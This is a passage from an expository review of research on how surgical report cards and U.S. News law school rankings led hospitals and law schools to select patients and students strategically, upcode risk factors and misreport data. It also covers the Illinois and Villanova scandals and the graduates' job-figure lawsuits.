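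Dranove and colleagues stress that sicker patients still did much worse than healthier ones in this version. This is limited reassurance, because their equation gives every state and every year its own average but uses a single figure for the gap between sicker and healthier patients wherever there was no report card. If New York's sicker patients had always been readmitted with heart failure unusually often, or if the gap had been growing nationwide, the difference would show up in the equation as an effect of the report cards. The separate trend can't correct for this, because it applies to sicker and healthier patients alike. The estimated widening of the gap in heart failure readmissions is 2.27 points with or without the trend.

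It is also unclear what would have harmed these patients so much. In the main results, their angioplasty rate fell by 1.5 points and their bypass rate barely changed, but their heart failure readmissions rose by 2.1 points. Even if every missing angioplasty had led to a readmission, that would not account for the whole rise. Dranove and colleagues consider the size plausible because hospitals probably became more cautious with sick patients in other ways and treated them later, but the researchers couldn't observe most of those changes.

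It is also difficult to measure how ill patients were. Across the country, the average bypass patient was more than a year older in 1994 than in 1987 but had spent less on hospital care the year before, which makes the later patients sicker judged by age but healthier judged by earlier spending. This may be why Peterson and colleagues, who also used Medicare records, thought New York's bypass patients were at increasing risk.

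There is therefore strong evidence that the report cards shifted surgery toward healthier patients, but much weaker evidence that this did serious net harm. Dranove and colleagues caution that they had at most four years of data after publication began, when mostly the same surgeons were still operating. Over a longer period, weak surgeons might leave and others might invest in better care. The researchers also blame the design of these two report cards, which graded an operation that surgeons could decline to do, rather than report cards in general.

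### Inside New York and Pennsylvania

*The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) compared New York's hospitals with one another, rather than with those in other states, from 1991 to 1999. In the year after the state first marked a hospital's death rate as significantly high, the hospital lost about five of its 50 or so bypass patients a month. All of the lost patients were at lower than average risk. If the hospital had begun turning away high-risk patients, their number should have fallen, but it did not. The hospital's adjusted death rate dropped by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.8 percent.

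That is more movement of patients than Jha and Epstein found, and a more favorable result than Dranove and colleagues reported. But a bad mark usually reflects bad luck as well as poor care, so some of the improvement would have happened without the report. The data also begin in 1991, after the first report, and cover only patients who had surgery. If every hospital had become more cautious when publication began, Cutler and colleagues would not have seen it. They also measured risk using the registry's list of conditions, which misses some frailty.

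Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues found in *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?* that in Pennsylvania, too, poorly rated surgeons did fewer operations after the ratings came out. Unrated surgeons also did fewer, while well-rated surgeons did no more than before.

Report cards on hospitals and on surgeons may have had opposite effects. A hospital that wants a low death rate should give its hardest cases to its best surgeon, but that surgeon has a reason to object once the state publishes results for each surgeon. *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?* (Zhang, 2011) tested this with New Yorkers who arrived at emergency departments with heart attacks between 1986 and 1993. After the hospital report cards, hospitals in Manhattan and Brooklyn became better at matching sick patients with good surgeons, relative to hospitals elsewhere. Some of that gain disappeared after the surgeon report cards.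 Zhang found no overall effect in the state and suggests that competition between hospitals explains why Manhattan and Brooklyn differed.

Zhang also retells the case of a hospital where the most skilled surgeon was fully booked with planned operations, so two surgeons with little training in adult heart surgery were doing most of the urgent ones, which were usually harder. After an internal review, the hospital hired someone to take over some of the planned work, moved its best surgeon to the difficult cases and asked the other two to stop doing bypass surgery. None of this required a change in the number of sick patients who had surgery.

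### Black and Hispanic patients

Surgeons who can't see every risk may rely on stereotypes. If they believe that Black and Hispanic patients do worse than the state's model predicts, they may operate on fewer of them to protect their rates, whether or not the belief is true. In *Racial profiling* (2005), Rachel Werner and her co-authors looked for this by comparing racial gaps in the treatment of heart attack patients in New York with those in other states, before and after New York's first bypass report card.

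The gap in bypass surgery rates between white patients and Black and Hispanic patients widened in New York after the state published its report cards, and did not widen significantly elsewhere. The gaps in angioplasty and catheterization, which the state was not yet grading, showed no such change, so a general worsening of care for minority patients is an unlikely explanation. Over the following years the gap in bypass surgery shrank back to about its earlier size, so surgeons may have been most cautious when the report cards were new. The study counts operations and does not show how many of the patients who went without surgery would have benefited from it.

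Commonwealth Fund's *Quality Report Cards, Selection of Cardiac Surgeons, and Racial Disparities* describes a more hopeful study by Dana Mukamel and her colleagues. They compared patients' surgeons in periods with and without report cards, and concluded that published grades could help minority patients reach better surgeons. This is compatible with what Werner and her co-authors found, because they studied which patients had surgery, while Mukamel and her colleagues studied who operated on those who did.

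### Angioplasty in the 2000s

Joynt and colleagues (2012) used Medicare records to compare heart attack patients in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, which published angioplasty results, with patients in nearby states that did not. Patients in the reporting states were less likely to have angioplasty, and the difference was greatest among those at the highest risk. For Massachusetts, the study also covered the years before reporting. Angioplasty was about as common there as in the nonreporting states before publication began, and less common afterward. But there was no clear difference in deaths, according to a summary by the New England Journal of Medicine. The odds of dying were 8 percent higher in the reporting states, with a margin of error from 4 percent lower to 20 percent higher.

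*Association between public reporting of outcomes with procedural management and mortality* (Waldo, McCabe and colleagues, 2015) compared heart attack patients in two states with public reporting, New York and Massachusetts, with those in six nearby states without it. It covered 84,121 patients of all ages from 2005 to 2011. In the reporting states, the odds of dying in the hospital were 21 percent higher. The odds of having angioplasty were 19 percent lower overall and 42 percent lower for patients in cardiogenic shock or cardiac arrest.

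Among patients who had angioplasty, however, the odds of dying were 29 percent lower in the reporting states, while among those who did not have it, the odds were 30 percent higher. A report card that covered only angioplasty would have made New York and Massachusetts look very good, even though heart attack patients as a whole were more likely to die there. All three figures could result from doctors steering the frailest patients away from the procedure.

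Joynt and Waldo disagree about deaths less than it seems, because their margins of error overlap. Their methods may explain some of the difference. Waldo and colleagues counted only deaths in the hospital, while Medicare's records also include deaths after discharge. Counting only hospital deaths makes a state look worse if its patients stay longer. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* (Singh, Mendirichaga and colleagues, 2019) used the same type of hospital data for the same years and found that patients in cardiogenic shock typically stayed 12 days in New York and Massachusetts and nine in nearby states.

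The missing procedures probably can't explain all of the extra deaths either. Suppose that in the other states 40 percent of patients had angioplasty and 6 percent died. Waldo and colleagues' figures would then mean about five fewer procedures and 1.2 more deaths per 100 patients in the reporting states. The missing procedures could explain those deaths only if roughly one in four of these additional untreated patients died for lack of angioplasty. Angioplasty usually prevents far fewer deaths than that.

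Singh and colleagues give another reason to suspect that the states differed in ways besides reporting. They found that shock patients in the reporting states were less likely to get mechanical support for the heart and more likely to die. But the difference in deaths was concentrated among patients who had not had a heart attack, and an angioplasty report card would affect few of them. Among heart attack patients, the odds of dying were almost the same in both groups of states.

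Cardiologists seem to have avoided risky cases. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) cites a 2018 survey in which almost two thirds of the responding cardiologists in New York and Massachusetts said they had avoided angioplasty at least twice because they feared a bad result would hurt their published figures. Whether more patients died as a result depends on which patients they avoided. Mauro Moscucci, a cardiologist quoted in *Public Reporting Reduces PCI Rates in AMI Patients*, suggested that the findings might draw attention to procedures that seem appropriate but don't help certain patients. New York later stopped counting shock patients in its published angioplasty results, and what happened after that change is better evidence on this question than any comparison of states.

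British cardiologists may have behaved differently. Their professional society began publishing individual results in 2012, and Kelham and colleagues studied more than 120,000 angioplasty patients in London from 2005 to 2015. Deaths within 30 days had been rising before publication began and fell by 35 percent afterward. Patients got older and sicker over the decade, and more were in shock, so doctors were not obviously avoiding hard cases. But the study had no comparison group and did not include patients whom cardiologists turned down for the procedure.

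### Newer ratings of valves and children's hearts

In 2020, U.S. News began rating hospitals on transcatheter aortic valve replacement, in which doctors replace a narrowed heart valve through a blood vessel. HMP Global Learning Network's *Effect of Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement Program Rankings on Case Selection* describes a difference-in-differences study presented at a 2025 conference. Before the ratings, hospitals that later got average or poor ratings treated slightly sicker patients than the top-rated ones. Afterward, all hospitals treated healthier patients, and the change was largest at the lower-rated hospitals.

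The researchers blamed the ratings, but 2020 was a bad year to test this. American regulators had approved the procedure for low-risk patients in 2019, which was bound to make the average patient healthier. Hospitals that had started with sicker patients had more room to shift toward healthier ones, and the pandemic disrupted planned procedures everywhere.

In *Public Reporting and Case Selection in Congenital Heart Surgery*, Jayaram, Hall, Spertus and colleagues (2026) studied 16,401 operations on heart defects present from birth, at 18 American hospitals that chose to join a public reporting program between 2016 and 2019. The death rate was 3.4 percent before a hospital joined and 2.5 percent afterward, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for the difficulty of the cases. Patients' predicted risk dropped by 0.5 percentage points as soon as hospitals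 joined, which is more than half of the fall in the death rate.

Such a sudden drop is hard to explain except by a change in which patients were chosen for surgery. The hospitals' results had also been improving relative to expectations before they joined. Joining was voluntary, so some may have waited until their results looked good. Reporting would then have seemed to improve results when much of the improvement came earlier. The study can't show what happened to the riskier patients, who may have had surgery at better-equipped hospitals.

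### Grading the disease instead of the operation

When a hospital is graded on all its heart attack patients, a patient's death counts whether or not the hospital operates, so refusing surgery lowers the death rate only if the patient is better off without it. The grade also rewards hospitals for treatment that makes an operation unnecessary. Dranove and colleagues recommended that researchers test report cards of this kind. *Performance of Hospitals When Assessing Disease-Based Mortality Compared With Procedural Mortality* (2020) later compared grading by disease with grading by procedure, because Nathan, Xiang and colleagues had the same concern that grading angioplasty makes doctors avoid high-risk patients.

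California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness in the 1990s. Dranove and colleagues found no reliable sign that publishing them changed who had surgery in those states, and heart failure readmissions there fell by 0.6 of a percentage point relative to other states. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the two states relied on discharge abstracts and Dranove and colleagues doubted that doctors paid much attention to the results.

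The distinction also matters when reviewers combine studies. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a 2016 review, lists Dranove and colleagues' estimate for all heart attack patients alongside studies of other groups. Waldo and colleagues' figures show that deaths among treated patients can fall while deaths among everyone with the disease rise, so averaging the two kinds of result doesn't show what happened to either group.

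Grading hospitals on all patients with a disease has drawbacks too. Most heart attack patients never have bypass surgery, so even a large improvement in surgeons' work would hardly change a hospital's death rate, and patients would learn little from the grade about whom to choose for an operation. Individual surgeons are also hard to grade this way, because they aren't responsible for patients who are never referred to them. The method also requires a list of everyone with the disease, which hospitals have for heart attacks but not for people with narrowed arteries who might benefit from planned surgery. Most bypass patients come from that second group.

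## How law school admissions changed

Law schools report every year how many people applied, were admitted and enrolled, along with the new students' test scores. These figures show that applicants moved toward higher-ranked schools by modest amounts and that the top schools' lead in test scores grew. They are much weaker evidence about who lost places or financial aid as a result, and researchers have had no law school data comparable to the Medicare records of heart attack patients.

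### How applicants responded to a change in rank

*Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) combined the U.S. News ranks with admissions figures from the 1996 to 2003 editions of the official guide to accredited law schools. At the time, the magazine numbered only the top 50 schools and sorted the rest into three lower tiers. Sauder and Lancaster compared each school with itself in other years, because a school like Yale would attract strong applicants even without the rankings. This method removes the effect of anything about a school that stays the same, such as its location. They also adjusted for school size and for national changes from year to year.

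The table gives their estimates for the top 50 schools, with the effect of a ten-place rise if each place counts equally. LSAT scores run from 120 to 180.

| | One place higher | Ten places higher |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | +19 | +186 |
| Share of applicants with an LSAT score of 160 or more | +0.13 points | +1.3 points |
| Share of applicants the school accepts | −0.20 points | −2.0 points |
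| Share of accepted students who enroll | +0.18 points | +1.8 points |

About 68 percent of the top 50 schools changed rank each year, mostly because their scores were so close that trivial differences reordered them. Applicants were therefore probably responding to the rank itself, since little else about the schools had changed.

The University of Wisconsin, for example, fell from 23rd to 43rd in 1997. Its applications then dropped from 1,915 to 1,536, and applications from people with LSAT scores of 160 or more dropped from 614 to 444. Other top schools also lost about 9 percent of their applications, so the fall in rank may explain about 200 of Wisconsin's lost applications. On average, a fall of 20 places is estimated to reduce applications by about 370.

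In *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?*, Stake and Alexeev (2015) suggest another explanation for some of these results. Many schools published tables of the share of applicants they accepted at each combination of test score and grades. Applicants may have used those tables, instead of the ranks, to decide where they had a chance. That could explain why people with high scores applied to the top schools, but not why a school got more applications as it became harder to enter, or why more of the students it accepted then enrolled.

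Sauder and Lancaster's data imply that a fall in rank led to only a small further fall, although many deans feared a spiral. Each additional percentage point of applicants with scores of 160 or more raised a school's next rank by about half a place. By the estimate in the table, a school that falls ten places loses about 1.3 percentage points of such applicants, which lowers its next rank by only another 0.6 of a place.

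### Whether old ranks produce new ones

Reputation surveys could do more to make a school's rank self-perpetuating. They made up 40 percent of the classic formula, and few law professors know much about most of the schools they rate. A professor with no opinion of a school may rely on its rank from the previous year. The law professor Jeffrey Stake called this an echo effect in *The Interplay Between Law School Rankings, Reputations, and Resource Allocation* (2006).

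Stake looked for schools whose reputation rank among professors differed from their overall rank. If the magazine's rankings influence professors, a school that is 10th in reputation but 20th overall should slip in the next reputation survey. In the years before 1997, reputation moved about a tenth of the way toward the overall rank each year, so this school would have slipped to 11th. In later years the movement was smaller, and chance could explain it. Lawyers' ratings, by contrast, moved more strongly toward the overall rank in later years. Stake suggests that students who had chosen their schools by rank had by then become lawyers.

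Some of this pattern could appear even if nobody read the rankings. If a survey rates a school too high by chance, the school's overall rank will tend to be lower than its reputation, because the rank also depends on many other figures. The next survey will probably correct the error, and in the data that correction would look the same as professors following the magazine.

Stake and Alexeev dealt with this problem better in the later study. They bought U.S. News figures for the rankings from 1994 to 2013 and used a statistical method designed for numbers that depend heavily on their own past values. They still found that professors, lawyers and applicants responded to earlier ranks, particularly for lower-ranked schools. Stake's first study had found that professors' ratings followed the ranks more closely for top schools than for others, so the two studies differ on where the effect is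 largest.

Schools gain more from gaming the rankings because a better rank in one year can echo into the next. Stake and Alexeev describe a school that admits a smaller class for one year, which raises its median LSAT score from 160 to 164 and improves its rank. The better rank attracts stronger applicants, so the school can return to its old class size the next year and keep part of the gain.

An echo, in which a school's past rank influences the data used to compute its next one, also makes a ranking look better informed than it is. Stake found signs of this in the ratings by professors and lawyers and in entering students' test scores and grades, which together made up 62.5 percent of the formula. A reader might think several independent groups agree about a school, when each is partly responding to last year's rank.

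### High scores moved to the top schools

Henderson and Morriss (2006), in *Student Quality as Measured by LSAT Scores*, tracked law schools' median LSAT scores from the class that entered in 1992, the year U.S. News first covered every accredited school, to the one that entered in 2003. They grouped the schools by their 1992 rank.

| Rank in 1992 | Average median LSAT, 1992 class | Average median LSAT, 2003 class | Average change |
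|---|---|---|---|
| Top 16 | 166.5 | 168.2 | +1.7 |
| Rest of the top quarter | 162.0 | 162.5 | +0.5 |
| Second quarter | 158.1 | 158.5 | +0.5 |
| Third quarter | 156.6 | 155.1 | −1.6 |
| Bottom quarter | 153.1 | 151.9 | −1.3 |

The changes don't always match the difference between the two averages, because a few schools lacked figures for one of the years.

The gap between the top 16 schools and the bottom quarter grew from about 13 points to 16. If the 1992 differences had been partly due to luck, the gap should have narrowed, so something was widening it.

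The rankings are a plausible cause, but Henderson and Morriss had no unranked law schools for comparison. The schools at the top in 1992 also had richer alumni and closer ties to large law firms, which would have helped them even without the rankings. Henderson and Morriss later studied the longer history with Olufunmilayo Arewa, in an article described in ABA Journal's *Jockeying for position by law schools predated US News rankings*. They found little movement between the levels of the law school hierarchy since the 1920s, and concluded that schools were competing for position long before U.S. News ranked them.

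### What a median rewards

The median LSAT score made up only 12.5 percent of the ranking formula, but a 1998 study for the Association of American Law Schools found that it alone could account for 90 percent of the differences in rank. Schools with high scores also tend to have good reputations and plenty of money. A school that raised its median would not gain those as a result, so the study made the LSAT look more powerful than it was. Stake thinks law schools took the study as a reason to give the score even more weight in admissions.

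The median is the middle score when a school lists its students' scores in order. Suppose 50 students in a class of 101 scored 165 or more and the next scored 164. The median is 164. If the school replaces one of the lower-scoring students with someone who scored 165, the median rises to 165. But if all 50 students below the middle had scored ten points lower, the median would still be 164.

A school can therefore raise its median while its average falls. Suppose 50 students in a class scored 168 and the other 50 scored 160, so the median and the average are both 164. If the school replaces the bottom 50 with one student who scored 165 and 49 who scored 150, the median rises to 166.5 and the average falls to about 159.

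A law school that wants to raise its median LSAT score has reason to divide its scholarship money among several applicants just above its target. Henderson and Morriss imagine a school that wants a median of 159 and has $15,000 for scholarships. It could offer all of it to one applicant with a score of 170, or $3,000 each to five applicants with scores of 160. The five would help the median far more, because a score of 170 counts no more toward it than a score of 160. Henderson and Morriss had heard that schools widely used scholarships this way, but they had no data on individual awards.

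U.S. News also counted the median undergraduate grade average, which it calculated separately from the median test score. In the class of 101, 51 students must reach the target score and 51 must reach the target for grades, but only one student has to do both. The other 100 places could go to 50 people with high scores and poor grades and 50 with the reverse. An applicant who falls just short of both targets doesn't help either median, even if she would make a better lawyer than most of the people who get in. Stake suggested using the median of an index that combines each student's score and grades, so that a school would gain nothing from admitting such lopsided applicants.

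The medians covered only the entering class, so a school could also raise its median by shrinking that class and rejecting the applicants with the lowest scores, then recover the lost tuition by accepting transfer students in the second year. Henderson and Morriss found that, among schools in the top quarter, a first-year class 10 percent smaller was associated with a median 0.37 points higher. Chance alone would produce a link that strong about one time in 12, but the size is plausible. If the middle half of a class spans five points and the school drops the lowest-scoring tenth, the median should rise by roughly half a point.

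Henderson and Morriss measured only the drop in class size. They suspected that schools filled the empty places with transfer students, and they cite a president of the Association of American Law Schools who knew of one elite school that did this. Lower-ranked schools could get a similar result by moving weaker entrants into part-time programs, because part-time students' scores did not count toward the rankings at the time.

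Stake sees almost no benefit to students in transferring, which makes them start at one school and finish at another. That seems too strong, because these students choose to move and get a degree from a school they prefer. But they would have been better off if that school had admitted them in the first place. The schools they leave lose some of their most successful students.

Stake also proposed that U.S. News count only the 75th percentile of test scores and grades, the level that a quarter of the class matches or beats. To raise both figures, a school would need to choose at most half of its class by scores and grades, and could judge the rest on other qualities. He argued that the ranks would barely change, because the 75th percentile had a correlation of 0.99 with the average of the 75th and 25th percentiles, which the magazine was then using. But schools were trying to raise both percentiles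 at the time. If only the 75th counted, schools would compete harder for students in the top quarter, and those students' scores would become a poorer guide to the rest of the class.

This evidence on scholarships and transfers is about 20 years old. In 2023 U.S. News gave test scores much less weight, which should have weakened schools' incentive to pursue high scores. But however much the median counts, a school still gains no more in the rankings from a student far above its target than from one just above it.

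### Who lost

Applicants who needed financial aid but didn't have high scores were the most likely to lose out. In interviews with Espeland and Sauder, admissions staff described moving scholarship money away from such students. Higher Ed Dive, an education news site, summarizes Espeland and Sauder's book as finding that the pursuit of LSAT scores reduced Black and Latino enrollment and increased aid to wealthier white and Asian applicants. The summary gives no figures for either claim, and the statistical studies did not measure aid by need or compare the chances of applicants from different racial groups.

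The argument that rankings reduce racial diversity is mainly an inference. Average LSAT scores differ between racial groups, so a school that gives the score more weight will admit fewer people from the lower-scoring groups unless it makes an effort to avoid this. Espeland and Sauder's *Rankings and Diversity* reports that many administrators and professors worried about this effect. U.S. News began publishing a separate diversity index in 2001 but left it out of the overall rank, so admitting a more diverse class did not improve a school's rank.

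In principle, a school can admit almost half of its class with low scores without lowering its median, but schools don't seem to have done so. Stake found that over about seven years up to 2005, the 25th percentile score at the average school rose by 0.47 points a year, about twice as fast as the 75th percentile. Growing numbers of applicants may explain part of the rise, but Stake also blames the publication of the 25th percentile, which made low scores more visible. Law School Transparency, a group that publishes data about law schools, points out that scores below that level remain hidden.

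Later enrollment figures are consistent with the inference about race but don't prove it. Between 2010 and 2013, Black and Hispanic students became more likely to attend law schools with low median scores, while white and Asian students became more likely to attend schools with high median scores. Applications to law school were falling sharply in those years, which also changed which schools students could get into.

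Students who paid full price may have lost too. Henderson and Morriss argue that top schools used their strong position to raise tuition, and that students with lower scores helped pay for discounts for those with higher scores. Tuition for out-of-state students rose by about $15,600 at the top 16 schools between 1993 and 2003, compared with $10,100 in the bottom quarter, but it roughly doubled in both groups. Sauder and Lancaster found no sign that a better rank led a school to charge more, while Stake and Alexeev found that rank had some effect on tuition outside the top 40.

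### What applicants gained

Before 1990, applicants had to rely on guidebooks, advisers and people they knew. In 1990, U.S. News complained that it was easier to compare compact disc players than professional schools. Its rankings gave everyone, including people with no lawyers in the family to ask, the same figures on every accredited school.

Applicants can learn something about a school's students from its median LSAT score, though not how well the school teaches. Stake, a severe critic of the rankings, accepts that the LSAT is the best single predictor of first-year performance in law school. Henderson and Morriss cite research showing that it also moderately predicts who will pass the bar exam, even among students with the same law school grades.

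When law schools compete for high scorers, they mostly move the same people around, and the money they spend doesn't increase the number of able students. The competition can also lead schools to give less weight to other qualities. Stake describes research by Marjorie Shultz and Sheldon Zedeck, who interviewed lawyers, judges, clients and others and identified 26 factors that matter for effective legal work. These include practical judgment, diligence and honesty, which neither test scores nor grades measure well.

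Many applicants apparently chose a lower-ranked school for a cheaper degree or a better local job market. Henderson and Morriss found that, outside the top quarter of schools, median scores rose more at schools whose graduates had less debt and at schools in cities where large law firms were growing. An extra $10,000 of average debt was associated with a median about a third of a point lower.

The country's largest law firms interviewed at far more of the highly ranked schools than the others, but they did not strictly follow the rankings. Of the 200 largest firms, 114 interviewed at Howard University, a historically Black school in the third tier, compared with 100 at Yale. Stake and Alexeev also found no evidence that a change in a school's rank affected its graduates' salaries or chances of employment. A student who turns down a scholarship to attend a school ranked a few places higher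 may be paying for a difference that employers ignore.

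## Audits, investigations and lawsuits over reported data

Hospitals and law schools supply much of the data used to grade them. Auditors, investigators and courts have found problems in those data, ranging from generous interpretations of a definition to invented test scores.

### A sudden rise in lung disease

*Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) examined the state forms that New York's hospitals had filled out. Several illnesses appeared to become far more common among bypass patients between 1989, when the registry opened, and 1991.

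| Condition recorded before surgery | 1989 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (lasting lung damage, often from smoking) | 6.9% | 17.4% |
| Unstable angina (chest pain that is getting worse or comes on at rest) | 14.9% | 21.8% |
| Congestive heart failure | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Kidney failure | 0.4% | 2.8% |

At the most extreme hospital, the share of patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from less than 2 percent to more than half. Green and Wintfeld calculated that the increase in recorded risk factors could account for 41 percent of the fall in the state's risk-adjusted death rate. (The fall itself was, by coincidence, also 41 percent.) But the unadjusted death rate, which doesn't depend on recorded risk factors, fell too.

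Chassin and colleagues, replying for the state, said that hospitals had underreported these conditions at first and that the state had changed some definitions as it refined its model. An independent audit had found the data reliable overall, although the state asked two hospitals to recode some of their data.

This is a reasonable defense of the hospitals' honesty, but it does little to show that the 41 percent fall in the adjusted death rate was real. Suppose 17 percent of bypass patients had chronic lung disease in both years, but hospitals did not record it on the 1989 forms for more than half of them. Even without any gaming, the 1989 patients would have looked healthier than they were, so the model would have predicted too few deaths for that year and made the adjusted rate too high. Part of the later improvement would then not be real. The whole fall is real only if the patients actually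 became sicker.

If analysts refit the model to each year's patients, predicted deaths across the state have to add up to actual deaths, so recording more illness helps a hospital in comparisons only if it records more than the others do. A hospital that reported chronic lung disease in half its patients probably gained a good deal, unless that many of its patients really had the disease.

### Telling upcoding from better records

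The most direct test is to reread the patients' charts. An auditor who hasn't seen the hospital's form lists the conditions that meet the state's definitions, then compares that list with the form. If the form lists lung disease but the chart contains normal breathing tests and no treatment, the entry is false. Rereading the 1991 charts would show whether that year's entries were true, but not why there were more of them than in 1989. To find out why, the auditor would also have to reread the 1989 charts and look for illnesses the hospital had left off its forms.

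An audit can also miss the subtler effect of extra testing. If a surgeon starts ordering breathing tests for everyone, the tests will reveal mild lung disease that nobody would have looked for before. Each new entry will match the chart. But if the model's estimate of the risk from lung disease is based on patients who were obviously short of breath, it will give the hospital too much credit for the mild cases.

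Auditors have to check dates as well. Kidney failure before surgery makes a patient riskier, while kidney failure afterward may be the result of bad care. A hospital that records a complication as an earlier illness gets credit for treating a riskier patient. Hannan explains this distinction in *When outcomes make headlines, patient care improves*. The problem is serious in billing records. *Using Medicare claims data to assess provider quality for CABG surgery* (1997) compared New York's registry with Medicare's records, using data on 13,577 patients, and found complications coded in the Medicare records as earlier illnesses. New York's form asks about the patient's condition before the operation, which should reduce such errors.

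Researchers without access to patients' charts can compare adjusted with unadjusted death rates. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* did this in England, where a national system alerts hospitals when their death rates look too high. After alerts about heart attacks and sepsis, most hospital trusts changed some of their coding. These changes raised the trusts' relative risk of death by 1 to 5 percent, so they didn't explain the later fall in death rates. Unadjusted death rates fell even more than adjusted rates, which would be unexpected if hospitals had merely added illnesses to their records.

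New York does less well on this test because its adjusted rate fell about twice as much as its unadjusted rate. Sicker patients would produce the same pattern, but the studies of Medicare records disagree on whether patients were sicker.

Doctors can disagree about whether a patient's angina is unstable, but a blood test can confirm kidney failure, so inventing it is risky. Yet recorded kidney failure rose sevenfold, more than any other condition in the table, which supports the state's view that hospitals had been careless in their recording in 1989. The hospital where half the patients were suddenly recorded as having lung disease is harder to excuse. Green and Wintfeld's figures probably reflect a mixture of better recording, loose definitions and some upcoding, and nobody has published a review of the old charts that would separate them.

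Hospitals can also undercount deaths, especially those that happen after patients go home. *Out-of-Hospital 30-day Deaths After Cardiac Surgery Are Often Underreported* compared the state's registry for 2014 to 2016 with state and national death records and found that hospitals often missed these deaths. Many of the omissions may be innocent, since a hospital may never hear that a former patient has died in another town. But they favor the hospitals that are worst at following up with patients, so the state needs the death records to compare hospitals fairly.

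The doctors on the Cardiac Advisory Committee are well placed to spot dubious entries. Some of them work for hospitals that the state grades, although the University at Albany describes the doctors as independent. The New York State Department of Health's report for 2013–2015 lists a surgeon at NewYork-Presbyterian as chair of the subcommittee on the surgery registry.

### False test scores at Illinois and Villanova

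In August 2011, someone told the University of Illinois's ethics office that the figures for the law school's new class looked wrong. The school had announced a median LSAT score of 168 and a median grade average of 3.81. *College of Law publishes corrected class profile* (Meisel, 2011) reported that the true medians were 163 and 3.70. The five-point LSAT error is almost as large as the difference, in Henderson and Morriss's figures for 2003, between the average top-16 school and the average school in the rest of the top quarter.

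The university hired a law firm, Jones Day, and a data analysis firm, Duff & Phelps. According to The Daily Illini's *College of Law investigation finds four years worth of misreported data* (2011), the investigators got ten years of raw data from the organization that runs the LSAT, which keeps its own records, so they didn't have to rely on the school's. By the end, they had found false figures for six classes, those graduating in 2008 and from 2010 through 2014, according to WILL's *UI Law School Investigation Complete*. The school had also published acceptance rates that made it look more selective than it was.

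The investigators blamed only Paul Pless, the assistant dean for admissions, whose numbers nobody at the school had checked. They concluded, in a report quoted in The National Jurist's *Illinois law dean falsified data for the money*, that he "knowingly and intentionally changed and manipulated data." His salary had risen from $72,000 in 2004 to $130,051 in 2011, and according to The Daily Illini's *College of Law investigation report released* (2011), he earned praise and raises for the improving statistics.

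One person could easily have misreported the data alone, because Pless's office turned the raw scores into the published medians and his superiors had reason to be pleased with the result. Above the Law (2011), a legal news site, mocked the idea that one person was responsible and put the cost of the investigation at $1 million. Its suspicion is understandable, because a university that pays for an inquiry benefits from a finding that the culprit has already resigned.

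The American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits law schools, publicly censured Illinois in 2012 and fined it $250,000. It also criticized an admissions program that involved no false data. The ABA normally requires every law student to have taken an admissions test, but it had exempted Illinois in 2009. The school used the exemption to recruit students who had not taken the LSAT, in a program designed mainly to improve its U.S. News rank, according to ABA Journal's *U of Illinois Law School Is Publicly Censured by the ABA*. Admitting a student with excellent grades and no LSAT score raises the median for grades without lowering the median for test scores, as admitting a student with a low score could.

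Villanova, a law school in Pennsylvania, had disclosed earlier in 2011 that it too had reported false admissions data. Blueprint Prep's *University of Illinois Law School in Hot Water (Again)* reports that Villanova was censured for inflating its LSAT scores and grades. Robert Morse, who oversaw the rankings at U.S. News, told the Associated Press that Villanova's errors were larger than those at Illinois (Mercer, 2011). Illinois had not yet sent U.S. News the figures for the class with the five-point error when the investigation began, which may explain Morse's comparison.

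Villanova fell from 67th to 84th in the rankings. The following spring, Illinois fell from 23rd to 35th (The Daily Illini, *Rankings drop after law school scandal*, 2012). Correcting the data caused part of each drop, and deans and lawyers may have added to it by giving the schools lower reputation ratings after the scandals.

False LSAT medians are unusually easy to expose because an outside organization holds every applicant's true score. The accreditor or the magazine could have asked it to confirm the schools' figures at any time. No outside organization has comparable records of what a law school spends on its library or where all its graduates work.

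### Accurate figures that mislead

For years, a law school could report a high employment rate by counting graduates with any kind of job. Suppose 200 people graduate, and nine months later 80 have permanent full-time work as lawyers. Another 30 have other professional jobs, 60 are waiting tables or doing part-time or temporary work, and 30 are unemployed. The school could truthfully advertise that 85 percent of its graduates were employed, although only 40 percent had the jobs they went to law school to get.

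The ABA's breakdown for the class of 2011 showed that about 55 percent of graduates nationwide had long-term, full-time jobs that required passing the bar. Many schools had been advertising employment rates of around 90 percent, and the breakdown showed that the difference lay mostly in which jobs they counted.

Schools could make salaries look better in a similar way. If 40 of the 200 graduates report what they earn, and most of those 40 work at large firms, their average is a poor guide to what the other 160 earn. The school doesn't have to hide anyone, because graduates embarrassed by their pay tend to leave the question blank.

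Law schools could also inflate their reported spending, which helped them because U.S. News rewarded schools for spending more per student. Legal publishers give law schools huge discounts on research databases, hoping that students will keep using them as lawyers. *The $8.78 Million Maneuver*, a 2005 New York Times article by Alex Wellen, described how the University of Illinois put a market value of $8.78 million on its subscriptions, about 80 times what it paid. At a school with 650 students, that would add more than $13,000 to reported spending per student without changing the databases they could use.

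Nearly every law school got the same discount, so reporting the list price did not show which schools offered their students more. It instead separated schools that used list prices from schools that reported what they had paid. There is still an argument for counting a donated service at its market price, since accountants often value gifts that way and a school with a valuable free database does have more to offer than a school without one.

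### Why the graduates' lawsuits failed

Starting in 2011, graduates sued more than a dozen law schools over their job figures. In *Gomez-Jimenez v. New York Law School*, nine graduates said the school had misled them by advertising an employment rate of around 90 percent without saying how many of the jobs were temporary, part-time or unrelated to law. They sued for the difference between what they had paid and what the degree was worth.

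A state judge dismissed the case in March 2012, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal that December. The appeals judges accepted that the figures had probably given some people an incomplete or even false impression, but noted that the school had never claimed all the jobs were full-time legal jobs and had disclosed that its salary figures came from only some graduates. They thought college graduates choosing an expensive professional degree could be expected to look beyond the school's figures. They also considered the claimed loss too speculative, because nobody could say what the degree would have cost or been worth if the school had published better figures.

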